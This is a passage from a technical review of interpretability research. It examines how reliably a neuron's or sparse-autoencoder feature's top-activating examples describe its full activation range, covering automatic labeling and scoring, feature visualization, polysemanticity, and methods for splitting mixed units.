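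On a large random sample, the correlation between prediction and activation is about 0.33, because the label doesn't cover recipes, which cause 98% of the neuron's activations. If half the test passages are instead drawn from those that activate the neuron most, the correlation for the same label is 0.99. The random half still includes recipes, but the difference between chess and everything else now accounts for most of the variation in activation.

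Tests on top-and-random sets can also miss that a label is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for automatic labeling, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" would have high recall because it covers all the activating text, but low precision because it also covers many uses of "stop" that don't activate the feature. The narrower label "stop after don't" would have high precision but low recall. A small test set will show that "stop" is too broad only if its random passages happen to contain the word in other contexts.

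*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 of the top-scoring GPT-2 XL labels on sentences written to fit or not fit them. The original scores used only the five passages that activated each neuron most and five random ones, which left little chance of finding false positives. In the new test, the labels averaged 0.64 for precision and 0.50 for recall. A high score on top and random passages is therefore weak evidence that a label describes everything that activates a neuron.

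### Labels from the top and labels from the whole range

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing the passages used to label dictionary features. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels, normally from 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each. For some features, the passages came only from the top of the activation range. For others, they came at random from all activating passages, or in equal numbers from different parts of the range.

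They scored the labels mainly with two tests that require less computation than predicting an activation for every token. In *detection*, a language model receives a label and several passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label. If the label is "tight end", a position in American football, the model should accept a passage where those words are marked and reject one where "about" is marked.

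Paulo and colleagues tested labels for more than 500 features, using 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages for each. They divided each feature's activating passages into ten equally large groups by activation and took ten passages from each group, so that the test covered the whole range. Labels written only from top passages had lower average accuracy in both tests than labels written from the whole range. They were more concise and specific, and led to fewer false positives, but also to more misses among weakly activating passages. Accuracy fell for every kind of label as activation weakened, though less steeply for those written from the whole range.

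When given passages from the whole activation range, the explainer sometimes wrote a label that was meant to cover all of them but was too broad to be useful. Random sampling and equal sampling from each part of the range gave very similar scores, so including passages from below the top mattered more than how they were sampled. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the most activating passages would not have shown the weakness of labels written from those passages alone.

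Their test contained equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, which makes broad labels look better than they would on ordinary text. Suppose a label matches 90% of activating passages but also 10% of the others. It would be 90% accurate in this test. But if the feature is active in one passage in 10,000, then among a million ordinary passages the label would match 90 correctly and about 100,000 wrongly. The precision of top-only labels therefore matters more in practice than a balanced test suggests, and labels from the whole range might no longer do better.

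Detection and fuzzing also don't account for how strongly a feature is active. Paulo and colleagues justify this by arguing that dictionary features are zero so often that predicting only whether they are active could capture most of their variation. That depends on how much the nonzero activations vary. If they follow an exponential distribution, as the idealized curve detector's do, knowing whether a rare feature is active accounts for only about half of the variation. A label could pass both tests without helping anyone predict whether a response is weak or strong.

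How extreme the top passages are also depends on how often a feature fires. In a dictionary with 131,000 features per layer for the language model Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times in a sample of 10 million tokens, including 15% that never fired. The top 40 examples are a fifth of all activations for a feature that fired 200 times, but only 0.02% for one that fired 200,000 times.

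### Scores that don't require reading the label

Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score uses fuzzing and takes its activating passages from different parts of the activation range. According to its description, the non-activating passages have random tokens marked in the same proportion. Chen reconstructed the marks for 1,001 stored scoring runs on GPT-2 small and found an average of 3.6 marked tokens in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones. In activating passages, the software marks only tokens that reach 30% of the passage's maximum, but it counts all active tokens in those passages to set the number of marks in non-activating ones.

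This makes it possible to score well without reading the label or the text. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number that non-activating passages get, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that had produced the stored scores were right 83.8% of the time. The rule's accuracy shows only that the shortcut exists. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the rule's accuracy fell to chance. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, the scoring model in the test, changed by only 0.1 percentage points, so it apparently didn't rely on the shortcut.

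The top-and-random sets from 2023 allow another shortcut, because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top passages first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for every token in the rest, and got an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, but the result shows how high a label can score just by separating top passages from random ones, with no information about which words in a passage activate the neuron.

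Labels can still carry information. For 49 dictionary features of GPT-2 small, Chen cut passages from web text at random positions, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Half of the passages usually contained an activation of the feature, and the other half were random. A commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average when it was given the right label, and at 0.013 when it was given another feature's label. Most of the 0.331 came from distinguishing tokens within a passage. Chen concludes that one can learn little about a label from the level of a published score, but doesn't find that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong.

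People can also judge labels over the whole range of activations, but this is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, introduces two techniques to reduce the cost. In its main study, which used neurons from vision models, three people rated each of 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and label. By the supplement's estimate, the resulting correlations would still be off by 20% to 25%. At that price, checking one label for each of the 34 million features that Templeton and colleagues extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $75 million.

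### One feature from weak to strong

A few concepts are so easy to recognize in text that a simple program can check a feature for them at every level of activation. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* did this for a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of the small language model it studied.

| Tokens | Share in Arabic script |
|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% |
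| Tokens where the feature is barely active | 25% |
| All tokens where the feature is active | 81% |
| Tokens with an activation above 5 | 98% |

Someone who saw only the strongest examples would correctly conclude that the feature responds to Arabic script, but three quarters of its weakest activations occur on other text. Even so, Arabic script is about 190 times as common among the weakest activations as in the training data overall.

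The top examples also can't show where the feature fails to respond. It didn't fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", where another feature fired instead. Over 40 million tokens, its activations had a correlation of 0.74 with a program's estimate of whether the text was Arabic script. That is high compared with the scores for neurons, but it leaves almost half the variation unexplained.

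Some features' weak activations may be more consistent than they appear when a simple program classifies the text. A second feature responds to DNA sequences such as "TGGAGT". All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, but the program classified many examples with weaker activations as not DNA. The researchers checked a sample of these disagreements and found that all but two were DNA. The program had rejected some sequences because they contained spaces.

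Other weak activations probably come from imperfections in the dictionary. Anthropic suggests that a feature may point at a slight angle to the direction the network uses for a concept. If the angle is 10 degrees, the feature still picks up 98% of the signal from the right direction, but it can also pick up 17% from an unrelated one. The unrelated signal would then appear mainly among the weak activations, and the top examples would look clean.

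### How much the weak activations matter

Anthropic argues that interpreting strong activations correctly matters most because they have larger effects on the model's predictions. In this one-layer model, a feature's effect on the score of each possible next token is roughly proportional to its activation. The researchers checked this by setting the Arabic feature to zero. The model then predicted Arabic text less well, even where the feature had been only about half as active as in the strongest examples, though the effect was smaller there. They say the argument rests on conjecture for larger models.

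Even if the effect is exactly proportional, the strongest activations can account for little of the total because they are so rare. The table shows what would happen with exponentially distributed activations:

| Activations included | Share of total effect |
|---|---|
| Weakest 50% | 15% |
| Strongest 50% | 85% |
| Strongest 10% | 33% |
| Strongest 1% | 6% |
| Strongest 0.1% | 0.8% |

If the feature fires 100,000 times, the top 20 activations supply about 0.2% of its total effect. The argument is therefore a good reason to worry less about the weakest half of the activations, but not to look only at the top 20, since most of the effect comes from activations in between. Strong activations probably account for more of the Arabic feature's effect than this calculation implies, because Anthropic describes a distinct main group of activations on Arabic text.

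In a broader check, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled equally from each. The rater could usually form a confident and consistent interpretation of a feature, but could not form even a hypothesis for the median neuron. For features, examples from the higher intervals fit the interpretation better than those from the lower ones.

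This tests much more of the range than the top examples do, but it still underrepresents ordinary activations. With 100,000 exponentially distributed activations, about 65% would fall in the lowest interval, yet that interval would supply only an eleventh of the sample. Paulo and colleagues instead used groups with equal numbers of activating passages, so their samples reflect how often weak and strong activations occur.

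Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger model. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fit the label of each of four features. It rated all the strongly activating text as highly consistent with the labels. The weaker activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Another feature responded to transit infrastructure, from trains and tunnels to wormholes.

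A label based on the top 20 passages for the bridge feature would therefore be too narrow but roughly correct. That is much better than the result for the image neuron whose formulas ranged from a windmill to a closet. However, the researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, and rated only text that activated them. The ratings therefore measure precision, but not how many mentions of the bridge leave the feature inactive. They also don't rule out that other features activate weakly on unrelated concepts.

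### Labels from weights and outputs

Top passages remain the usual starting point. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to label neurons that respond to more than one thing, and one agent begins by proposing explanations from strongly activating text. *Circuit Insights* argues that this makes sense for neurons, because their activations are often noisy, but that researchers should use the whole range of activations for units designed to represent a single concept. One could equally argue the opposite, since the top examples should be enough if a unit really represents only one concept. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that dictionary features may be better suited to descriptions based on their top inputs. The bridge feature supports both arguments, because its weaker activations are related to the bridge but not limited to it.

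To sample the whole range, *Circuit Insights* sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins and draws 100 examples. It weights each activation by $1/n^{0.9}$, where $n$ is the number of activations in its bin, so a bin with 1,000 times as many activations as another contributes only about twice as many examples. This keeps rare strong activations in the sample, but the sample doesn't show how common each kind of activation is. The method then hides the words that didn't contribute to each activation, so that the model writing the label doesn't have to infer which words mattered.

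A second method in the same paper, WeightLens, needs neither a dataset nor a language model to write the label. It works on features from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes:

1. Multiply the feature's input weights by the vector that represents each token in the vocabulary, and keep the tokens with unusually high results.
2. Find features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
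3. Run each of these tokens through the model and discard any that don't activate the feature.

The remaining tokens form the label, which doesn't depend on the passages in a particular dataset. This avoids the problem of the BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset. For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, the labels matched or outperformed those from existing methods. But many features depend on context, and the weights alone don't show how often or how strongly a feature fires in ordinary text.

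Some units are easier to describe by what they make a model write than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation, although no simple description of the input explains when it fires. Its label had a detection score of only 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. Across features, those with poor input-based labels tended to have slightly better output-based ones. A unit whose label scores badly may therefore be interpretable by its effects, although knowing those effects isn't enough to predict when it will be active. Descriptions of a unit's inputs and its effects do often agree. In Anthropic's test, Claude used labels based on activating text to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, with 50% expected by chance.

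### Optimized prompts

Optimization can also find text that activates a unit more strongly than any passage in a dataset. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson and colleagues look for a prompt $x$ that maximizes

$$f(x)-\lambda H(x),$$

where $H(x)$ measures how surprising the model finds the prompt's tokens on average. The search repeatedly replaces tokens and keeps the best prompts, using the gradient to choose promising replacements. It does this for several values of $\lambda$ at once. With a small $\lambda$, the search can end in strings that hardly resemble language. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the prompt closer to normal text but usually lowers the activation. The penalty plays the same role as the constraints on optimized images, and it has a similar weakness, since fluent text isn't necessarily text that people write.

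For the neuron that responds to "for example", the search found a misspelling and an odd combination of phrases, which a search through top passages might miss. But such prompts are even less typical of ordinary text than the top passages are, and neither the prompts nor the passages explain the neuron's weaker activations.

Optimized prompts may be more useful for testing a label than for writing one. If a neuron is labeled "for example" and the search finds a fluent prompt that strongly activates it without any such phrase, the label is incomplete. Finding no such prompt would be weaker evidence that the label is complete, because the search can get stuck before finding one and because it targets strong activations, not the moderate ones that labels based on top-activating inputs are most likely to miss.

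## Units that respond to several unlike things

The prompt or photograph that activates a unit most can sum up the unit only if the unit responds to one kind of thing, and many units respond to several. A *multifaceted* unit responds to visibly different forms of one concept. For example, the class unit for "grocery store" in CaffeNet must respond to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a storefront seen from the parking lot. A *polysemantic* unit responds to unrelated concepts. *Feature Visualization* describes one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies.

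It can be hard to tell whether a unit responds to several unrelated things or to one feature they share. Neuron 271 in a late layer of ResNet-50 responds to toy windmills and to dogs' ears. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the neuron detects triangular shapes, which both have, although the mixture looks arbitrary.

### Blended and missing parts

Suppose a unit adds up the evidence for a cat, $a$, and the evidence for a car, $b$, and an image has limited room for both, so that $a^2+b^2\le 1$. A picture of a cat alone has $a=1$ and gives an activation of 1. But the activation is highest, about 1.41, when $a$ and $b$ are both about 0.71, so gradient ascent produces something half cat and half car. If the unit instead responds to whichever is stronger, $\max(a,b)$, a cat alone and a car alone both give the maximum activation of 1. Gradient ascent then produces only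 one of them, depending on where it starts.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that optimized images looked so odd partly because they blended different kinds of input. Bell peppers can be red, green or yellow, and the optimization isn't restricted to one color, so different areas of the image may become fragments of different peppers.

The photographs that most activate a unit don't blend the different things it responds to, but a short list of them can leave one out. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, 2023) examined the 100 images that most activate neuron 35 in a late layer of Inception V3. Most showed apples or sports, and three showed mainly a net-like pattern. If those three were scattered at random through the 100, the usual grid of the top nine images would contain none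 of them about 75% of the time. The optimized image for the same neuron was a blend that people couldn't interpret.

### One starting point for each facet

Erhan and colleagues had found that ascent from different noise images mostly led to the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues therefore started from averages of real photographs, one for each facet:

1. Gather images. For a class unit, take all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, take the 1,000 photographs out of 50,000 (2%) that activate it most.
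2. Run each image through the network and record the activations of one layer. For class units, this is the layer just before the output, which has 4,096 numbers.
3. Compress these numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most. Then place the images on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Divide the map into $k$ clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of $k$ centers and moves the centers until they settle. For class units, $k$ was 10.
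5. For each cluster, take the 15 images nearest the center and average them pixel by pixel.
6. Run gradient ascent from each average, with a total variation penalty and small random shifts.

Gradient ascent starts from an average of 15 photographs, a blur with the rough colors and layout of one facet, and fills in the detail. Averages of 15 worked better than single photographs or averages of 50, 100 or 200. For the movie theater unit, the method produced rows of seats in front of a stage, as well as the outside of the building by day and by night. For the bow tie unit, it produced ties on a white background, on people and on cats. CaffeNet's top label for some of the "grocery store" images was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second, as might happen with a real photograph of a fruit display.

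The clusters come from the photographs, so the optimized images aren't independent evidence that a unit has these facets. An image optimized from a green blur will tend to stay green whether or not color affects the unit's activation. The method also returns ten images because it is set to find ten clusters, even if the unit has two facets or thirty. For class units, though, its choice of photographs helps in studying ordinary behavior, because it includes every training photograph of the class, however weakly each one activates the unit. It leaves out photographs of other classes that also activate the unit.

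### Rewarding differences

Olah and colleagues describe this approach as having had limited success and propose a simpler one that needs no photographs. It adds a *diversity term* to the objective, the same term that led them from dogs' heads to fur. To compare the images that they optimize together, they first summarize each one by a table called a Gram matrix. If $h_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$ in some layer, the entries are

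$$G_{ij}=\sum_{p} h_i(p)\,h_j(p).$$

An entry is large when two channels are strongly active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, moving a snout from left to right hardly changes the table, so the images can't become "different" that way. The diversity term adds up the cosine similarities between the tables of all pairs of images $a$ and $b$, with a minus sign:

$$C_{\text{diversity}}=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}.$$

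Here $\mathrm{vec}$ turns a table into one long list. Two identical images have a similarity of 1, the maximum, so they reduce the objective most.

For the dog-head unit, the term produced images without eyes and one with upward curves, whereas the single optimized image had only downward curves. For a unit in a later layer, the term produced images of several kinds of ball.

The term rewards any difference between the images, including differences that have nothing to do with the unit. Olah and colleagues warn that it can make unrelated things appear, such as eyes. It can also divide a unit's facets unnaturally. One might want soccer balls in one image and tennis balls in another, but nothing in the term favors that division. Something missing from one of the images is therefore better evidence than something added, and the conclusion about fur rests on something missing. If an image without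 eyes activates the unit strongly, the unit doesn't need eyes to respond, but eyes that appear in only one image may be there just to make it different.

For the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, the diversity term produced all three. It can't explain why they share a unit.

### Superposition

One explanation is superposition, which lets a network store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction across several neurons. For example, in a network with two neurons and three concepts, cats might raise the first neuron's activation by 1, cars the second's by 1, and boats both by 0.7. Later layers can tell the three apart as long as they rarely occur together, since a cat next to a car would activate the neurons much as a boat does.

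The first neuron now responds to cats with an activation of 1 and to boats with 0.7, so its top photographs show only cats. Superposition can therefore produce moderate responses that the top examples don't show. It doesn't have to affect every neuron. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), neurons with one meaning and neurons with many can coexist in a layer, perhaps because the network has dedicated neurons for its most important or frequent concepts, while the rest share neurons.

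If concepts are directions, researchers can study directions instead of neurons. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, argue that a neuron's preferred input is not enough to understand what a network represents and is sometimes misleading. They recorded a layer's activations on a million photographs and used a statistical method to find the main directions in which these activations vary. They then optimized an image for each of many evenly spaced points along every direction, from the lowest value to the highest. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, they recovered all seven properties they expected from earlier research, such as the angle of an edge and the contrast between blue and orange.

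A series of images like this shows the middle of the range as well as the ends, but not how common each value is. The researchers also had a list of what to look for, and they point out that nobody has one for the later layers, where most of the puzzling units are. Studying directions instead of neurons may not be enough either. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, cites evidence that a single direction can represent unrelated concepts at different magnitudes.

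### Splitting a unit

O'Mahony and colleagues look for directions that separate the concepts mixed in one neuron. They take the 100 images that activate it most and compare the whole layer's activations, which are 2,048 numbers per image. Images whose activations are closer together than a chosen distance go in the same cluster. After removing outliers and clusters with fewer than five images, they average the activations in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length one. They use these averages, called *concept vectors*, as the new units.

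For neuron 35, the method gave one vector for apples and one for sports. The three images of nets formed a separate cluster that was too small to keep, and only 52 of the 100 images remained after all the steps. For neuron 1, which responds to underwater scenes, the method finds either one concept or two (scuba divers and everything else), depending on the chosen distance.

Eight people, three of them experts, tested the vectors from the first eight neurons in the layer. They always found the one image that belonged to a different concept, and they agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. This small test shows that each vector's top images share a theme, but not that a neuron's vectors together cover everything it responds to.

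Comparing whole layers can make images seem more different than they are to a neuron, because the activations reflect everything in the picture. For example, one neuron in ResNet responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its top images also contain airplanes or boats. PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, compares only what contributed to the neuron's activation. For each of the top 100 images, it computes how much every unit in the layer below contributed, using the same formula that Hamblin and colleagues used to find maximally tense images. PURE then sorts the images into two clusters by their contributions and treats each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. It assigns a new image to the cluster whose center is closest to the image's contributions.

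PURE separated one neuron's images into lipstick and wild boars, another's into printed letters and orcas, and a third's into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Dreyer and colleagues measured the separation by using CLIP to compare the relevant parts of the images. Images within a PURE cluster were more alike, and images in different clusters less alike, than when the clusters were based on the layer's activations.

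By this measure, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer looked clearly mixed, and most seemed to respond to one subject. O'Mahony and colleagues found some mixing in the majority of the neurons they analyzed. The two teams studied different networks and used different criteria for mixing, so the share of mixed units remains uncertain. CLIP can also separate images that the network responds to in the same way. It put the windmills and the dogs' ears in different groups, although both apparently activate neuron 271 because of their triangular shape.

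Neither method changes the network. DUNE, by Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), replaces a unit with several subunits whose activations add up to exactly the original one. It works on layers where the unit is a weighted sum of the layer below:

1. Collect the places in images where the unit is most active.
2. For each place, multiply every lower unit's activation by its weight. This gives its exact contribution to the sum.
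3. Cluster the patterns of contributions with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself and leaves ambiguous cases out.
4. Give each cluster a subunit. If a lower unit contributes clearly more to some clusters than to the others, its weight goes to the subunits for those clusters. Otherwise, divide the weight equally among all subunits.

Suppose a unit has weights of 2 for fur, 3 for wheels and 1 for edges. Fur matters in the cat cluster, wheels matter in the car cluster, and edges matter about equally in both. Splitting the unit gives a cat subunit with weights of 2, 0 and 0.5 and a car subunit with weights of 0, 3 and 0.5. For a photograph with a fur value of 2, a wheel value of 0 and an edge value of 1, the original unit's activation is 5. The cat subunit's activation is 4.5 and the car subunit's is 0.5, which add up to 5. The network's output stays the same for every input,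 including inputs not used in the clustering.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. OpenAI researchers had listed one neuron in the last layers of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions of that neuron included quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an".

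To test the descriptions, the researchers generated new text for each one and measured how often it activated the neuron more than ordinary text did, where chance is 0.5. The best of a neuron's five descriptions averaged 0.85, but the average over all five was only 0.65. Descriptions borrowed at random from other neurons averaged 0.52, and the best of five borrowed ones reached 0.65, because picking the best of five favors descriptions that score well by chance. The neuron's own descriptions do carry information, but a neuron with five of them doesn't necessarily respond to five concepts, because the number was fixed in advance, as it was for the ten facets of the grocery store.

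### Parts that never reach the top

All these methods can split only what they collect, and most of them collect from the top. The earlier example of a unit that responds to 100 dogs at about 9 and to 5,000 cars at about 5, in a dataset of 100,000 images, shows how much the cutoff matters:

| Method | Where it looks | Dogs collected | Cars collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors, PURE | top 100 images | 100 | 0 |
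| PRISM | top 1% | 100 | 900 |
| Multifaceted visualization (units inside the network) | top 2% | 100 | 1,900 |
| DUNE | about the top 16% | 100 | 5,000 |

Concept vectors and PURE would identify the unit as detecting only dogs, since no clustering can find cars in a sample of 100 dogs. With a lower cutoff, the rare dogs might be grouped with the cars, or the method might discard them as it discarded the nets.

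In its main experiment, DUNE kept two random patches from each of about 1.28 million photographs and used the 400,000 that activated a unit most. The estimated cutoff is roughly the 84th percentile, about as low as the hardest queries in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. Bağcı and colleagues note that a larger collection includes a broader range of activations and may capture more concepts. Even so, a part of the unit's behavior that is missing from the collection will not get a subunit. Its activation will be spread over the existing subunits, because their activations must add up to the unit's.

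### Whether better units make extremes reliable

Many researchers hope that dictionary features will solve this problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as highly monosemantic (each stands for one concept) and usable in place of neurons. If so, a feature's top examples would at least show the right concept, though they might not show how strongly the feature responds to ordinary cases of it.

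Testing this requires a measure of how mixed a unit is. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, have a model such as CLIP turn each of a unit's $n$ top examples into a list of numbers $v_i$. *Clarity* is the average similarity of all pairs:

$$\text{clarity}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

To measure *polysemanticity*, they split the examples into two clusters, add up the lists in each, and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. Suppose 15 of 30 examples show cats and 15 show cars, and two examples have a similarity of 0.9 if they are in the same cluster and 0.3 if they are not. Clarity is then about 0.59 and polysemanticity about 0.67.

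The measures agreed with the judgments of more than 200 crowd workers, with correlations above 0.74. ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers. The narrow ResNet-18 had more mixed units than wider networks, as one would expect if superposition comes from a shortage of neurons. Penalizing activity during training, as sparse autoencoders do, made units clearer and less mixed.

But the crowd workers judged the same kind of top examples that the measures use. If the 30 strongest examples all show cats, clarity is 0.9 and polysemanticity is close to 0, even if the unit also responds to cars at lower activations. We therefore can't use these measures to determine whether a unit's strongest activations are a good guide to the rest of its range.

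The scores also depend on the model that compares the images. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average similarity between two images is 0.52 when measured with CLIP but 0.07 with DINOv3. A related score based on such similarities was highest with CLIP for every dictionary they tested. Their alternative needs no outside model. It takes random pairs of images that activate a feature above its average and, for each pair, divides the number of features active on both images by the number active on at least one.

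This measure covers activations well below the top of the range, and it gave a very low score (0.05) to a feature whose top images mixed animals, textures, boats and food. However, it relies on the assumption that a concept usually appears in similar surroundings. A feature that fires on zebras, shirts and flags could get a low score even if it responds only to stripes.

Bağcı and colleagues measured both ends of the problem on the vision transformer DINOv2. They scored how similar a unit's top 100 images are to the network itself, and how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation across all test images:

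| Units | Similarity of top images (0–100) | Correlation of prediction with activation | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36 | 0.10 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19 | 0.11 | 77.6% |
| Semi-NMF (a simpler decomposition) | 51 | 0.26 | 78.3% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 52 | 0.33 | 81.3% |
| DUNE | 65 | 0.34 | 84.3% |

One concept predicts a DUNE subunit or a feature from a good dictionary about three times as well as it predicts a neuron. But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in activation. The procedure chose the concept to fit a whole set of images, so a label based on just the nine top images would be unlikely to do better.

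Units whose top images looked alike weren't always the most predictable. When three vision-language models compared grids of nine top images, they preferred Semi-NMF's to every other method's, but six other methods had more predictable units. Units from two simpler variants of DUNE had more similar top images than DUNE's units but were considerably harder to predict.

Some mixing may be inherent in how dictionaries learn. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that, for data made up of known concepts, forcing features to be less mixed makes the dictionary either less sparse or less accurate. To see why, suppose two concepts of strength 1 occur together and point in perpendicular directions. The usual training penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate features, but only about 1.41 for one feature pointing between them, which rebuilds the activations just as well.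 If the concepts nearly always occur together, training favors the mixed feature.

Making a dictionary sparser can reduce a feature's responses to unlike things but cause it to miss inputs it should respond to. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looks at features that identify letters. In a dictionary with 640 features active at a time, the main feature for a letter fired on at least half of the tokens for 8.9 different letters on average. With only 40 active, more specific features often fired instead of the main one. The main feature's top examples might then all show the right letter without revealing the many cases where it doesn't fire.

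Zhang and Wang (October 2026) argued in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the usual evaluations hide mixed features because they count every feature equally, although some contribute far more activation than others. In the dictionaries they examined, which had thousands of features each, the ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. They call a feature's average share of the total its *dominance*, and they compared the most dominant quarter of features with the rest in more than 600 dictionaries for language models.

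For each feature, a language model wrote an explanation from strongly activating examples. Another model used the explanation to rank three new examples by activation, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's range. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant features and 64.1% for the others, compared with one time in six by guessing. The gap was larger for some designs, such as BatchTopK dictionaries (61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least), and two of the seven designs showed no significant gap.

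A gap of 2.3 points is small, and a wrong order doesn't prove that a feature is mixed, since the explanation might be poor or the feature's strength hard to judge from text. Zhang and Wang have better evidence of mixing from 210 small dictionaries trained on artificial data, where the true concepts are known. The dominant features in those dictionaries were also less likely to fire within a single concept. For predicting ordinary behavior, overall accuracy matters more than the gap. Explanations based on strong examples work far better than chance across the rest of the range, but they get the order of three examples wrong more than a third of the time, even for the less dominant features.

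Dominant features were also more likely to duplicate one another. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, two features had nearly the same effect on the model's output when Zhang and Wang added each one's direction to the model's activations. Their top examples would suggest separate functions, since one fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only 7 times, out of 316 firings for one and 57 for the other.
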